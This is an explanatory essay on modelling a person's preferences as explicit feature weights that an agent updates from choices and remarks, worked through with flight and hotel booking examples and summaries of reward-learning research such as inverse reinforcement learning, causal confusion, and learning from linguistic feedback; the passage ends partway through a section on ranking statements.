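# Modelling a person's preferences with explicit parameters so that an agent can learn them from language

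## What explicit preference parameters are, and what else an agent could store

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from what they say and do, so that a software agent can choose for them. One approach represents these preferences with explicit parameters, which are numbers attached to named properties of the options, such as a flight's price or airline. The agent then treats each remark the person makes as evidence about those numbers. Other approaches store something else, or nothing at all, and behave differently when the person's situation changes.

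*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), a study of flight booking, opens with the sentence "I'd like the JetBlue flight". Suppose a traveller types this while looking at two flights, a JetBlue one for $400 and a Delta one for $300, and the agent books the JetBlue. The next day she needs another ticket, and Delta still costs $300 but JetBlue has gone up to $700. What the agent does now depends on what it stored from the first booking.

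If the agent stored only the booking, it has followed her instruction but has no other information to guide its next choice. It must either ask her again or repeat its last purchase. If it repeats the purchase, she pays $400 extra for an airline she has so far chosen only when it cost $100 extra.

If the agent keeps weights on named features, it raises the weight for JetBlue after the first booking. When it compares flights tomorrow, it adds up the weighted features of each one, and a large enough difference in fare outweighs the preference for JetBlue.

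The agent could also have stored her sentence in a text profile, a record of preferences in plain sentences that a language model reads when it makes a decision. Given the sentence and tomorrow's fares, the model would probably choose Delta, because its training text includes a lot about how people shop. But the sentence doesn't specify the fare at which the choice should change, and a different model may switch at a different fare.

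The agent could also have shifted a preference vector, a list of learned numbers that represents the person but has no assigned meaning for each number. Its choice tomorrow would then follow patterns the system learned from other people's data. If travellers with similar vectors dropped their usual airline when the fare nearly doubled, the agent would drop JetBlue too. That may well be the right choice, but nobody could tell which number represents the person's liking for JetBlue.

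*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants built on large language models, describes current systems that store preferences as numerical weights, text or learned vectors. A designer can use several of these forms at once.

### Scores, weights and choices

An option is anything the agent could choose for the person, here a flight. A feature is a measurable property of an option: its fare, or whether JetBlue operates it (1 if so, 0 if not). A weight is the number that sets how much, and in which direction, a feature counts for this person. The preference function multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

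score(option) = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

Papers in robotics mostly call this a reward function and economists call it a utility function. The weights are the explicit parameters.

If the traveller has a weight of +1 for JetBlue and −0.5 for every $100 of fare, the $400 JetBlue flight scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the $300 Delta flight scores 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. She prefers JetBlue by half a point. Only the difference between the scores matters, not that both are negative. Dividing the JetBlue weight by the fare weight expresses her preference in dollars, which is easier to grasp. Flying JetBlue is worth an extra $200 to her. At tomorrow's fares of $700 for JetBlue and $300 for Delta, JetBlue scores −2.5 and Delta scores −1.5, so she prefers Delta.

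People do not always pick the option with the higher score, so a model of their choices needs some room for error. The Bradley–Terry model provides it:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the lead grows. A lead of 0.5 gives about 0.62, which is the probability that this traveller picks the $400 JetBlue flight. Tomorrow she picks JetBlue with probability 0.27. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula from a simpler idea, in which every item has a positive strength and its probability of beating a rival is its share of their combined strength. The formula follows if the strength is e raised to the score. The same idea extends to more than two options, and economists call that version the multinomial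 logit. Adding a $350 flight on a third airline, which scores −1.75, lowers JetBlue's probability from 0.62 to 0.48.

Doubling both weights leaves JetBlue worth $200 but raises the first probability from 0.62 to 0.73. The ratios of the weights therefore represent the person's preferences, and their overall size represents how reliably she follows them, so a weight of +1 has no meaning on its own.

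*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the rule's assumptions about people: preferences never run in a circle, a single number captures an option's worth, only the difference between two such numbers affects the choice, and separate comparisons are independent. It adds that real preferences often violate these assumptions.

The agent does not know the weights, so it holds probabilities over possible weights, called the prior before it sees a piece of evidence and the posterior afterwards. To get the posterior, the agent uses Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each candidate set of weights by the probability that a person with those weights would have produced the evidence, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the agent thinks a traveller is equally likely to be one of two kinds. The first kind has the weights above, and the second dislikes high fares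 just as much but does not care about airlines. The first would pick the $400 JetBlue flight with probability 0.62, and the second with probability 0.38. After seeing the traveller pick that flight, the agent raises its probability for the first kind from 0.5 to 0.62. A second identical choice would raise it to 0.73.

Real systems do the same with many more candidates. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), a robot starts from a uniform prior, asks which of two movements a person prefers, and updates with the logistic rule after each answer. The assistant in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) allows each preference only five values (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), but eight features already give 390,625 candidates.

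### Why anyone would want the weights, and what they cost

The most practical reason is that weights carry over to new choices. The traveller has never seen a $150 flight on a small regional airline, yet the agent can score it from the fare and the airline. But a liking for JetBlue doesn't help the agent choose a hotel, although the weight on price might help somewhat.

Weights also let the agent state its uncertainty precisely enough to decide whether a question is worth asking. Under the posterior of 0.62 and 0.38 from above, if JetBlue costs $150 more than Delta, the JetBlue-lover would still want JetBlue and the other traveller would want Delta, so the agent has good reason to ask. If JetBlue costs $400 more, both candidates favour Delta and the question would waste her time. The agent could instead ask a language model how sure it is, but this worked poorly in *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo,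 Li and Stein, 2026), where a language model estimated people's preferences and gave a plausible range for each estimate. The ranges were so narrow that they had to be widened about sixteenfold. This is a single method on particular choice tasks, but it suggests that a model's stated uncertainty can't readily replace a posterior.

An agent may also need to combine different kinds of evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes treating almost any human behaviour towards a robot as a choice from a set of alternatives, whether it is a comparison, a demonstration, a shove, a sentence or a press of the off switch. In this model, people are more likely to make a choice the better it serves their preferences. All of this behaviour is then evidence about one preference function, and the agent can combine it by multiplying the probabilities. Suppose our traveller,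 some time after picking JetBlue, remarks that it is her favourite airline, and suppose a JetBlue-lover is three times as likely to say this as someone indifferent to airlines. Her choice had made the odds on the JetBlue-lover 1.65 to 1. The remark raises them to about 4.9 to 1, a probability of 0.83. This arithmetic is easy, but the factor of three is hard to obtain.

Finally, a person can inspect the result: a traveller can read "You will pay up to $200 more for JetBlue" and dispute it. Arcanjo and colleagues point out that the coefficients have no natural units, so they express them as amounts of money, such as what a passenger would pay to save an hour of travel. A text profile is also readable, and most people would find it more pleasant to read. Xu and colleagues list interpretability as an advantage of textual memory and find little of it in vectors. But with weights, the number the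 traveller reads is the one that determines the booking, so if she corrects it to $50, she knows exactly which future choices will change.

A drawback of explicit parameters is that someone must choose them first. If a traveller likes JetBlue for its legroom but the model has no feature for legroom, that preference will be included in the airline's weight, and the agent will choose wrongly when Delta refits its cabins to add legroom. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) uses Bayes' rule to combine three kinds of feedback when the robot knows the relevant features in advance, then drops that assumption because robots often do not know them. A closed set of parameters is difficult to define for films, so *BED-LLM* (2025) uses a paragraph describing the viewer's tastes as its target. Flights are easier because airlines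 supply their features already in columns.

### From actions to preferences, and from words to actions

Inferring a preference function from behaviour is an older technique than inferring one from language. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the agent looks for behaviour that scores well under it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This is attractive because the reward function is, in Ng and Russell's words (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*), the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

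Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call this degeneracy and treat it as a key issue. The flight example has this problem. A third traveller might not care about airlines and might enjoy paying more, with a weight of +0.5 per $100. She would pick the $400 JetBlue flight over the $300 Delta with probability 0.62, the same as the JetBlue-lover. The agent cannot tell the two apart however often it observes this choice. It needs to observe a different one, such as tomorrow's, when the third traveller would take the $700 JetBlue flight with probability 0.88 and the JetBlue-lover would take it with probability 0.27.

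Researchers have handled degeneracy in more than one way. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their method tries to perform about as well as the expert it observes, though they concede that it may never recover the expert's actual reward function. That is enough for an agent that only has to act well in familiar surroundings, but less useful to someone who wants to read the weights and trust them. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) combine prior knowledge with the observed actions into a probability distribution over reward functions, so the JetBlue-lover and the big spender both remain possible until a choice distinguishes them.

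Early systems that took commands in language translated each one into a fixed sequence of robot movements. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) objected that such a sequence often fits only one situation. They paired commands with demonstrations of what people wanted and learned a reward function for each command. Their robot could then carry out commands in new environments, and they could transfer what it had learned to a robot with different movements.

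*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) tried this on a larger scale, with 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts. The commands had the form "go to X" or "move X to Y", and each task came with ten demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning trained a neural network to compute a reward from a command and the agent's view of the room. In houses not used in training, an agent that planned with these rewards succeeded in 36.4% of tasks, compared with 8.5% for a network trained to copy the best actions.

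This is decent evidence for storing what a person wants instead of what the agent did, with two reservations. First, the planner that achieved 36.4% success knew exactly how each house worked. When the agent had to learn its behaviour from the same rewards by plain trial and error, success dropped to 8.0%. A booking agent doesn't have this problem, because it only has to score a list of flights. Second, the network's parameters have no names. Fu and colleagues criticise the 2015 system for its extensively hand-designed class of reward functions, which is again a drawback of explicit parameters. Their result supports storing some kind of preference function, but doesn't show whether it should consist of named weights.

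Both systems translate words into actions and then infer preferences from those actions. For a command like "go to the red door", this loses nothing, because the words already describe the whole goal. But if a traveller says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" and the agent turns this into a particular $400 flight, that choice fits a preference for JetBlue and a preference for expensive flights equally well. Her wording suggests she prefers JetBlue, since she could have said "the expensive flight". Lin and colleagues argue that the pipeline discards this evidence, and they recover it by modelling how speakers choose their words.

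### Language as evidence and language as interface

Replacing the traveller's sentence with a click on the same flight tests whether the agent learns anything from her words beyond which flight she chose. If the agent ends up with the same weights, it learned only from the choice, and language was just a convenient way for her to make it. If the weights differ, her words were themselves evidence of her preferences.

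The pipelines from words to actions to preferences fall on the interface side when a person uses them to choose a flight. So does the assistant in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, which updates its beliefs each round on the option the user turns out to prefer. The method of Arcanjo and colleagues is less clear-cut because it uses a language model to set the prior. The model receives a description of the task and, where available, a short profile of the person, for example a woman in a certain income bracket who commutes by train in second class. It then estimates what she would pay for a faster journey, and these estimates become the prior. The profile therefore influences the weights, but it describes her circumstances, and she never has to say what she wants. Once the prior is set, only her choices change the weights.

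On seven datasets of people's choices, the method's explicit model predicted up to 18 percentage points more accurately than a language model that read the past choices in its prompt, and it was never significantly worse. The comparison tested learning from choices, so it doesn't show which record works better with a person's remarks.

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had one person, the teacher, watch another steer a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes, and send comments by chat. Their learner keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the weights, which they call the teacher's preferences over features, and updates it after every comment. "I think Yellow is bad" lowers the weight on yellow regardless of what the robot has just picked up, which a single click on an object could not have conveyed. *QuickLAP* (2025) uses language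 models to interpret remarks. One prompt identifies the features a remark concerns, another estimates how their weights should change, and the update combines the result with evidence from the person's physical actions.

Remarks of this kind are descriptions, which state what a person values in general (such as "I avoid stopovers"), whereas instructions state what to do now. Descriptions are the obvious evidence about weights, but many sentences both describe and instruct, so an agent that treats words as evidence has to decide how much of each it is hearing. Lin and colleagues describe a user who says she likes "the cheap jetblue flight". She may be fond of JetBlue, or she may just be telling the agent which of three flights she means.

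## Choosing the features and the shape of the preference function

An agent can learn only the preferences that its parameters can express. However it interprets "the cheap jetblue flight", it can learn from the phrase only because its model already has features for price and JetBlue. If the user had asked for the flight with the friendliest crew, the agent could still have booked it, but it would have had no weight for crew friendliness to change. When a user has a reason that the model leaves out, the agent attributes it to the features it does have, as happened when the liking for legroom ended up in JetBlue's weight.

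### The quiet hotel

Suppose the traveller types "the quiet hotel". The quiet one costs $300 and is 3 km from the station. The only other hotel costs $200, is 1 km from the station and is on a loud street. The agent works out from the listings which hotel she means and books it. Its model of her preferences has features for price and distance but none for noise, so the agent updates that model only on which hotel she chose.

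To keep the arithmetic simple, this example limits the weight on price to −1 or +1 per $100 and the weight on distance to −0.5 or +0.5 per kilometre. The combinations give four possible travellers, and the agent starts with a probability of 0.25 on each. The quiet hotel costs $100 more and is 2 km further out, so its score minus the other hotel's is the price weight plus twice the distance weight.

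| Candidate | Lead of the quiet hotel | Probability of choosing it | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cheap and near | −2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Likes cheap and far | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Likes dear and near | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Likes dear and far | +2 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

The agent's probability that she likes high prices has risen from 0.5 to 0.69, and the agent has almost ruled out the first candidate. That candidate is the closest to her true preferences, which differ only in having a weight of +3 on quiet. This weight turns the lead of −2 into +1.

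On her next trip she can choose between two hotels, both quiet and both 2 km out, at $150 and $350. The posterior mean of the price weight is now +0.38 per $100, so the agent books the $350 room and she pays $200 extra for no benefit. More evidence of the same kind makes the error worse. After two more requests for a quiet hotel that is more expensive and further out by the same amounts, the probability that she likes high prices reaches 0.86. A more sensible prior only delays the error. If the agent starts out 80% sure that she likes low prices and 80% sure that she likes to be near the station, two such requests still leave it 59% sure that she likes high prices.

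A robot can also learn the wrong preference from a correction when it has no feature for what the person cares about. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a person pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay further away from her. The robot has no feature for its distance from her, so an ordinary update changes its estimate of how close she wants the arm to be to the table.

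Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another, so keeping a full posterior does not protect the agent when none of them fits. All four travellers in the table could describe her poorly and their probabilities would still sum to 1. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) makes this point and proposes that the robot also check how well any of its candidates explains the person's behaviour.

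In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of a missing feature in a simulated task where a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. They learned a preference function from comparisons between pairs of movements, then trained the robot to maximise it. When the model could observe the food, the robot succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. When it could not, the model put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, and the robot delivered the spoon but spilled the food, succeeding in 4.0% of attempts. A robot trained directly on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of attempts, even though it could not observe the food either. The missing feature therefore did little harm to the robot's ability to feed someone, but it led the model to infer the wrong preferences.

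### Who supplies the features

In Lin and colleagues' flight task, a designer supplied eight features: price, number of stops, longest stop, arrival time before a meeting, and one for each of four airlines. None of these describes cabin noise, so the preference function could not represent a preference for quiet cabins.

A language model is an easy second source of features. If asked what matters to people choosing hotels, it would almost certainly include noise levels. The problem is more often too many features than too few. Long lists tend to contain features that overlap. For example, *FaST* (2025), a method for personalising with little data, compares explanations using features that include how relatable an explanation is, how far it deals with practical applications and how far it focuses on human experience, and these surely overlap.

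*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) adds features as they are needed. A language model receives a human demonstration and the robot's current estimate of the preference function, proposes a missing feature, and writes code to measure it. The method then refits the weights, compares the new function's predictions with the demonstrations, and repeats the process if something is still missing. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) also allows features to be added. Its preference function is a weighted sum of concepts named in ordinary language, such as the safety or scenic value of a driving route, and a separate trained model scores how well each route satisfies each concept. Naming a new concept is easy, but someone still has to supply data to train that model to score it.

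The third source of features is choices that people have already made. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a 2025 abstract, learned features from six datasets of human preferences between chatbot answers. Five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal that could be predicted from numerical representations of the text. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the full method and extends it to seven datasets.

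The researchers first convert each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild this difference from 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair of answers. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". Another language model labels up to 300 other pairs using only the description, and the researchers keep the feature if these labels agree well enough with its values. They then fit a logistic model, much like the Bradley–Terry model, that predicts people's choices from each feature while controlling for the length of the answers.

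The named features predicted choices with an average area under the curve of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.766 for a large network trained on the same choices without any named features. Across the datasets, the named features achieved on average 67% of that network's improvement over guessing, and 84% of the improvement available from the embeddings. Losing about a third of the predictable signal seems acceptable if someone is going to inspect and correct the features. The features also have some connection with people's own reasons. Where annotators had explained a choice in writing, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, against 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

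These figures describe groups of people, and a feature's average effect can hide what one person wants. In the Community Alignment dataset, most annotators preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues gave each annotator a separate weight on this feature, which improved predictions of that person's other choices by up to 1.1% after 16 conversations.

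Extraction also finds only features that varied between the options. If every hotel in a booking history had been quiet, no procedure could learn from it that the traveller cares about noise. In PRISM, another of the datasets, the answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four deliberately diverse answers to each question, and these differed more in topics and values.

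Another extraction method, from *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025), compresses a set of choices into written principles. *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports that features discovered from data predicted people's choices better than a random set of the same size.

### When several explanations fit

The hotel table also contains the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described. The traveller who likes cheap, distant hotels and the one who likes expensive, nearby ones both choose the quiet hotel with probability 0.5, so in statistical terms the weights are not identifiable from this evidence.

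Adding a feature for quiet would not solve this by itself. If the quiet hotel always costs $100 more and is 2 km further out, its score exceeds the other hotel's by the price weight, plus twice the distance weight, plus the quiet weight, and the agent can learn only this total from the choices. The traveller's true weights give a total of +1, but someone who likes high prices and is indifferent to distance and noise can have the same total. To tell these two sets of weights apart, the agent needs a choice that breaks the pattern, such as one between an expensive, loud hotel and a cheap, quiet one. When features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, such choices are rare, so the agent learns slowly.

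A learned preference function may rely on a feature that only correlates with what the person cares about, an error called causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a related example from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent trained there can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin.

Tien and colleagues studied the problem in simulated robot tasks where they knew the true reward and used it to label up to 52,326 comparisons. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target. The learned reward function was 96.6% accurate on held-out data, but the arm trained on it succeeded in only 10.0% of attempts, compared with 82.7% for an arm trained on the true reward. It had learned to fold up and spin because speed was weakly correlated with reward in the training data. In the feeding task,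 the spoon approached the patient from the front in nearly all the examples. The model learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, so it gave a higher score to moving the spoon behind the patient's head than to feeding her.

High held-out accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right, since the held-out choices contain the same correlations as the training choices. Collecting more comparisons may not help much. In a third task, scratching an itch, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate only from 0% to 1.3%. Removing irrelevant features helped more. The arm's performance fell almost linearly as the researchers left in more irrelevant features, which is a good reason not to accept every feature that a language model suggests.

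A larger model did not reliably help either. In one comparison, a larger network came closer than a smaller one to the true reward on movements like those in the training data (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but was further from it on the movements the robot made after training (0.707 against 0.598). The extra capacity had let the larger network fit the training data more closely, including its correlations.

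A booking agent faces a milder version of this problem than these robots, because it picks from a list of real hotels and cannot invent a behaviour as strange as spinning. But an agent that searches ten thousand listings for the highest score will also tend to find unusual ones, where features that normally occur together do not. Extracted features carry the same risk. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34% less often, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions. An agent that interpreted the weight as a dislike of sustainability would avoid the topic even for someone who had asked about it.

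### Asking for the reason

One remedy is for the robot to identify what the demonstrations leave unclear and ask about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) builds on the observation that people who care about a feature keep it steady across demonstrations. If a feature varies widely, the demonstrations probably give little information about it. The robot then asks in words for a demonstration that addresses that feature. These requests recovered the preference function better than random ones did.

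A person can also say why she chose something. Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, showed people pairs of videos of a robot moving among pedestrians, asked which they preferred, and invited a written reason. GPT-4 translated each reason into a feature from a fixed list (distance to the goal, distance to people, speed), a judgement of whether the robot had done well on it, and a label for whether its value was high or low. If someone praised the robot for staying far from people, the method found the stretch of the preferred video where that distance was greatest and trained the preference function to score that stretch highly. If someone complained, it lowered the score. The method also trained the function on the choices themselves, with the usual Bradley–Terry model.

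In simulated tasks, the method learned faster with 200 comparisons than training on choices alone did with 400, though a program supplied the reasons and always mentioned a relevant feature. Training on reasons alone did much worse than training on both, with a final reward of 635 compared with 2,378 in a running task. In the test with people, which had 20 participants and 400 comparisons per group, the robot's reward reached just above 0.8 when training included reasons and about 0.6 with choices alone. Holk and colleagues attribute this to reduced causal confusion. That is plausible, but they compared performance and did not vary the correlations between features, so the gain could also come from having more information per comparison.

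Judged against a human labeller's answers, GPT-4 identified the right feature 86% of the time and the right judgement 77% of the time. About 12% of the features it reported were ones the person had not mentioned.

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also use what the person leaves out. They assume that when someone explains a choice by one feature, the other features did not matter to it. They then create new comparisons by swapping the other features' values between the options while keeping the same option preferred. Suppose the traveller says she chose the hotel "because it's quiet", and the model now includes quietness as a feature. Swapping the prices and distances produces a quiet hotel at $200 near the station and a loud one at $300 further out, with the quiet one still preferred. Her three-word explanation is enough to add this comparison, which was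 missing from her history.

In tests with simulated answers about which mushrooms to pick, where each mushroom was described by six features, the method needed fewer comparisons than learning from choices alone. It helped most when only one feature mattered. A study with 36 people gave similar results. But not mentioning a feature is weaker evidence that it doesn't matter than the method assumes. Suppose our traveller, to whom quiet is worth $300, picks a quiet hotel at $150 over a loud one at $550 and mentions only the quiet. The method would then swap the prices and infer that she would still choose the quiet hotel, even though it now costs $400 more than the loud one and she would not pay that much for quiet.

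### Conditions, cut-offs and requirements

So far, every preference has been a weighted sum, in which the amount each feature adds doesn't depend on the other features. Eight features need only eight weights, so an agent can learn a lot from a little evidence. But people don't always describe their preferences this way.

Suppose a traveller wants "a window seat, but only on long flights". A window is worth +1 to her on a long flight and nothing on a short one, and her fare weight is still −0.5 per $100. A weighted sum fitted to an even mix of flights gives the window a weight near 0.5, or $100. The agent then pays up to $100 for a window on a one-hour flight and refuses to pay $150 for one overnight, when she would pay up to $200. Adding an interaction feature, which equals 1 only when the seat is by the window and the flight is long, fixes this.

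If the agent can tell from the traveller's sentence which two features interact, it needs to add only one weight. Otherwise it has to include all 28 possible pairs of the eight features and learn 36 weights instead of eight. With five possible values for each weight, the number of candidate sets of weights rises from 390,625 to more than 10²⁵. The agent also needs evidence about the combinations, since a traveller's choices on long flights don't show whether she wants a window seat on short ones.

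A threshold, such as "nothing over $400", needs a feature that switches on at a certain fare. The agent must also learn that fare, and a choice between flights at $200 and $300 gives almost no information about it. If there are forty possible fares, the agent would need to ask up to six questions, each chosen to halve the remaining range, even if the person never makes mistakes. Ordinary bookings are much less informative than these questions.

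A traveller who needs step-free access will not give it up for a discount, but in a weighted sum a large enough discount can outweigh any feature. With a weight of +5 on step-free access and −0.5 per $100, a saving of more than $1,000 is enough. Her past choices can hardly show whether step-free access is an absolute requirement or a strong preference. If she chooses between hotels that are otherwise alike, twenty step-free bookings in a row have a probability of 0.87 under a weight of 5 and 0.999 under a weight of 10. It is safer to remove unsuitable hotels before scoring the rest, but the agent then has to rely on her to say what she requires. Misunderstanding her also does more harm when the agent filters. If she said "I need a window seat" only for emphasis, a filter may remove every good flight.

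A designer could avoid choosing the form in advance by using a more flexible function. Kalra and Brown, in *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees*, learn branching preference functions, which can express both conditions and cut-offs. They show on two test domains that people can read these trees, and *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) continues the work. The drawback is that each branch learns only from the choices that reach it.

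A neural network can in principle represent any of these forms, but results from the itch-scratching task suggest that it may not learn them. A scratch counted only if the robot touched the right place, moved far enough from its last point of contact and kept its force below a limit, so the true preference combined several cut-offs. Tien and colleagues gave the network every measurement it needed, removed irrelevant features, and tried more data and a larger network, but it still failed. Performance rose sharply when they added one feature, "scratched", which recorded whether all the conditions held. A person who states a condition outright supplies the same kind of feature.

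### Words with no agreed measure

"Quiet" can be measured in decibels, but the traveller who asks for somewhere "cosy" may mean a small room, a fireplace, low lighting or a family-run house. A feature based on the wrong meaning misleads the agent as badly as a missing feature.

Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, call such properties soft attributes and define softness as how far a description allows several valid interpretations. They tested the definition on 50 descriptions of school essays, from "should include an introduction, a body, and a conclusion" to "the ideas should be well argued". Some participants wrote down how they would judge an essay by each description, and others rated how soft it was. Descriptions rated softer tended to have received more distinct interpretations (a rank correlation of 0.73). But individual raters often disagreed, and the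 two coders who grouped the interpretations agreed much more on the number of distinct interpretations than on which ones belonged together.

The AttriFy system estimates an attribute's softness by asking a language model for ten ways to measure the attribute and calculating how much they differ. The score, from 0 to 100, correlated at 0.74 with people's average ratings. At 65 or above, the system asks a clarifying question before it builds anything, for instance whether a "novel" research paper is one with a new method, a new application or new findings. Between 30 and 65, it writes a short program to measure the attribute, shows the user a description of what the program computes, and then asks for clarification. At 30 or below, it writes the program and invites the user to suggest a change or a new topic. Describing the program to the user matters because a program named "calculate_creativity"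 may only count words.

Clarification usually helped in the study of essays. Softness fell by an average of 1.94 points on a five-point scale in dialogues that steadily narrowed a description, but rose again after a contradictory remark. Holter and colleagues built the system for text, so "cosy" would be harder to measure because a hotel's listing may not mention the lighting. They claim only that the user can see and change the resulting measure, not that it is the correct meaning of the word.

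People's answers about how much each quality matters to them may not show how they weigh the features that the agent can measure, although asking them would be simpler. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 participants in PRISM said they valued with how they rated 29,347 chatbot answers. Their stated priorities matched the qualities they perceived in the answers but revealed little about which concrete features raised their ratings. Written comments were more useful, since people who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings.

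## Turning a statement into a change in the weights

Suppose the agent has a feature for stopovers and the traveller says "stopovers are terrible". The simplest way to learn from this is a literal reading, which uses only what the words mean and ignores what she could have said instead. The agent works out which feature she means, whether it counts for or against a flight, and how strongly, then uses Bayes' rule to revise its probabilities over the weights.

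People also rank features ("price matters more than stops"), compare an option with the last one they saw ("slower than that"), and state requirements ("never Delta"). Each kind of statement needs a different update.

### A value: "stopovers are terrible"

Suppose the weight per stop can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and the agent starts out thinking these equally likely. It reads "terrible" as −1. Since people don't choose their adjectives that precisely, it also needs to know how likely someone with each weight would be to make a remark that reads as −1. A common choice is a bell curve centred on the person's true weight. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the update looks like this:

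| Weight per stop | Prior | Relative likelihood of the remark | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| +0.5 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| +1 | 0.20 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

The expected weight moves from 0 to −0.74. If her fare weight is −0.5 per $100, as before, the agent now expects her to pay about $148 to avoid a stop.

She never mentioned money, and the $148 depends heavily on two numbers the designer supplied. If the agent reads "terrible" as −0.5, the figure falls to $87. If it keeps −1 but halves the standard deviation, the figure rises to $188.

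Sumers and colleagues built an update of this kind in 2020 for their game of coloured shapes. Their program split each chat message at the punctuation and scored each piece with a sentiment analyser made for social media. A small classifier, trained on 685 remarks from pilot games, then identified what each score applied to. Praise such as "Keep it up excellent" applied to everything the robot had just collected. A suggestion such as "Top left would have been better" applied to the objects in that corner, and a description applied to the shapes and colours it named.

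The learner then fitted the weights by Bayesian linear regression:

sentiment = share₁ × weight₁ + share₂ × weight₂ + … + noise

The shares add up to 1 and divide the remark among the features it applies to. Each weight starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. When a remark concerns a single feature, the new mean is the sentiment multiplied by 25/25.5. "The light-blue squares are high valued" scored +13 for sentiment, which moves that weight from 0 to 12.7 and cuts its standard deviation from 5 to 0.7. But no object in the game was worth more than 10, so one remark makes the learner almost certain of an impossible value. This does limited harm to a robot that only has to tell good objects from bad ones, but it would matter more to an agent that weighs the preference against a fare.

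Praise is less informative. If the robot has collected one pink square and one yellow circle and hears praise that scores +17, both weights rise to 16.3. Each keeps a standard deviation of 3.6, because the robot can't tell which object the praise was for.

Sumers and colleagues first collected messages from 104 pairs of people, then paired 148 new participants with one of three artificial learners for ten rounds. The first learner used the literal reading. The second added two assumptions about how people talk: a remark with no detectable sentiment is positive, and unmentioned features are unimportant. The third was a small neural network trained on 388 rounds of human play to predict the weights directly from the words and the objects collected.

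| Learner | Average score, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| Literal reading | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Literal reading with two added assumptions | 42.8% |
| Human | 44.3% |

The human learners also saw their running score, so the comparison slightly favours them. The literal reading and the network did not differ significantly, but the added assumptions closed most of the gap to human performance. The first assumption helps because teachers often typed just "pink circles", which has a sentiment of zero. Without it, the regression infers with near certainty that pink circles are worth nothing, when the teacher plainly wants the robot to collect them.

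### A ranking: "price matters more than stops"

A ranking gives no value for either feature. Suppose the agent knows that the traveller likes low fares and few stops, but not how large the two weights are. It treats each size as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so both have an expected value of 0.5.

The possible pairs of weights fill a square, and the statement is true in the half where the price weight is larger. If the agent treats the statement as certain, it discards the other half. The expected weights then become 2/3 on price and 1/3 on stops, because those are the averages of the larger and smaller of two uniform numbers between 0 and 1.

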